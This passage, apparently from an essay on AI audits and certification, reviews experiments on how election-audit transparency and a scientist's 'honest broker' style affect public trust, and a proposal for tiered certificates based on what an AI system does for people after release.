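The same experiment varied whether audits posted their results publicly, gave them only to the media, or kept them secret. Public results raised confidence more than any other feature of the audit, and secrecy lowered it most. People also preferred audits that covered more ballots.

Finding small errors did not lower confidence. Audits that found a discrepancy of 10 ballots slightly raised it, and audits that found 0 or 100 made no clear difference. In a separate test, people who read that an audit had confirmed the winner were no more confident than people who read nothing about one. Those who also read that the audit had found a discrepancy of 0.02% or 1% were slightly more confident that the right candidate had won, perhaps because the figure convinced them that someone had really checked. However, it did not raise their confidence that the election was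 secure or that officials had counted votes as people intended.

These results support a certificate that lists the faults the auditor found. They are weaker evidence for publishing outright failures, because every audit in the experiment with exact percentages had confirmed the winner. An AI audit that found the product unsafe would be more like an audit that overturned an election. The company's managers would have the most reason to hide such a report, so a promise to publish has to come before the audit starts. *Trust in the Count*, the journal version of the study by Loffredo, Jaffe and colleagues, keeps the main conclusion that how people conduct an audit matters more than what they find.

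Regulators, insurers and business customers can also use published failures to judge the auditor's record, even if shoppers never read the reports.

### Leaving the value judgement to others

An auditor who calls a system "safe enough" is making one claim about how often the system fails and another about how much failure the public should accept. In *The Honest Broker versus the Epistocrat*, Post and Bienzeisler (2024) tested whether scientists keep more trust when they separate such claims.

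Three experiments in Germany, with about 2,000 people in each, covered closing schools during the pandemic, banning domestic flights and shooting wolves near homes. Participants read a news story that quoted a scientist for or against the measure. In some versions the scientist was an *epistocrat*, someone who treats research as settling a political question, and told politicians that they "must now listen to the science". In others the scientist was an *honest broker*, who gave the same finding and favoured the same policy but said that society should weigh it against other concerns.

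The honest broker style raised trust most among people whose own views opposed the scientist's advice. The table shows how much more such people trusted the honest broker than the epistocrat, in standard deviations, when their views were one standard deviation from the average on the side opposed to the advice.

| Advice | Trust in the scientist | Trust in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ban domestic flights | 0.51 | 0.57 |
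| Keep domestic flights | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Protect wolves | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Shoot wolves | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Close schools | no clear effect | 0.31 |
| Open schools | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The pandemic effects were smaller, possibly because people had already heard a year of argument about schools. People who already agreed with the scientist mostly trusted both styles equally. The main exception was supporters of open schools, who trusted the honest broker slightly less (−0.21 SD).

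The experiments did not include a scientist who reported a finding without giving advice, so they cannot show whether the honest broker gained trust or the epistocrat lost it. Post and Bienzeisler also did not ask whether participants changed their minds about the policy. They suggest that the epistocrat might persuade more people even while losing their trust. Trust and persuasion also moved in opposite directions in Petersen and colleagues' study, where candour about vaccines raised trust but lowered acceptance.

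For the city's emergency-call system, an auditor in this style would report that the software misplaced 3 urgent calls in 1,000 and that human staff misplaced 5, and let the council decide whether to use it. A sceptical resident could accept these figures and still oppose the purchase. Reporting only the error rates would give the auditor less influence over the decision, but more people would probably be willing to believe the next report.

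### Certifying results instead of procedures

Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certificates to cover what a system does for people after its release. They compared ten existing instruments, including the EU's high-risk rules and the Swiss Digital Trust Label, and found that none required evidence that an AI system benefits anyone. The EU rules scored "strong" on assurance but "partial" on giving the market a usable signal. Only the Swiss label scored "strong" on that signal.

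The proposed certificate would have tiers, like the silver and gold ratings for energy-efficient buildings. A company could reach the lowest tier with evidence that many developers already collect, such as safety tests and incident records. Higher tiers would require stronger evidence of good results in use. An independent body would carry out the assessments, publish its methods and conflicts of interest, and undergo checks on whether different certifiers reach the same verdicts.

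A certificate based on results should mislead fewer people than the Swiss label, which left out accuracy. But results take time to collect, so such a certificate cannot replace checks before release.

Certifying "benefit" also brings back the problem that honest brokers try to avoid, since a program that helps police find suspects faster may look beneficial to one resident and threatening to another. NTIA cites research on private certification of police technology that found low trust in both the police and large technology companies, especially in Black communities. Papakonstantinou and colleagues would involve the affected communities in defining benefit, which might make a certificate more legitimate to them. But communities disagree among themselves, and a seal that praises a product's social value could put people off, as the sticker on the light bulb did.

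They also consider the objection that buyers may not care enough about certificates to change what they buy. They propose building the certificate into government purchasing, investors' checks, insurance prices and regulation. A proposal to close a "trust gap" would therefore work mainly through the routes that depend least on public trust.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues report that in June 2026 Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont signed a law setting up a pilot programme for independent organisations to assess AI systems against safety and governance goals that the state defines. Elected officials will answer to voters for the goals, and the assessors can just report whether a system meets them.
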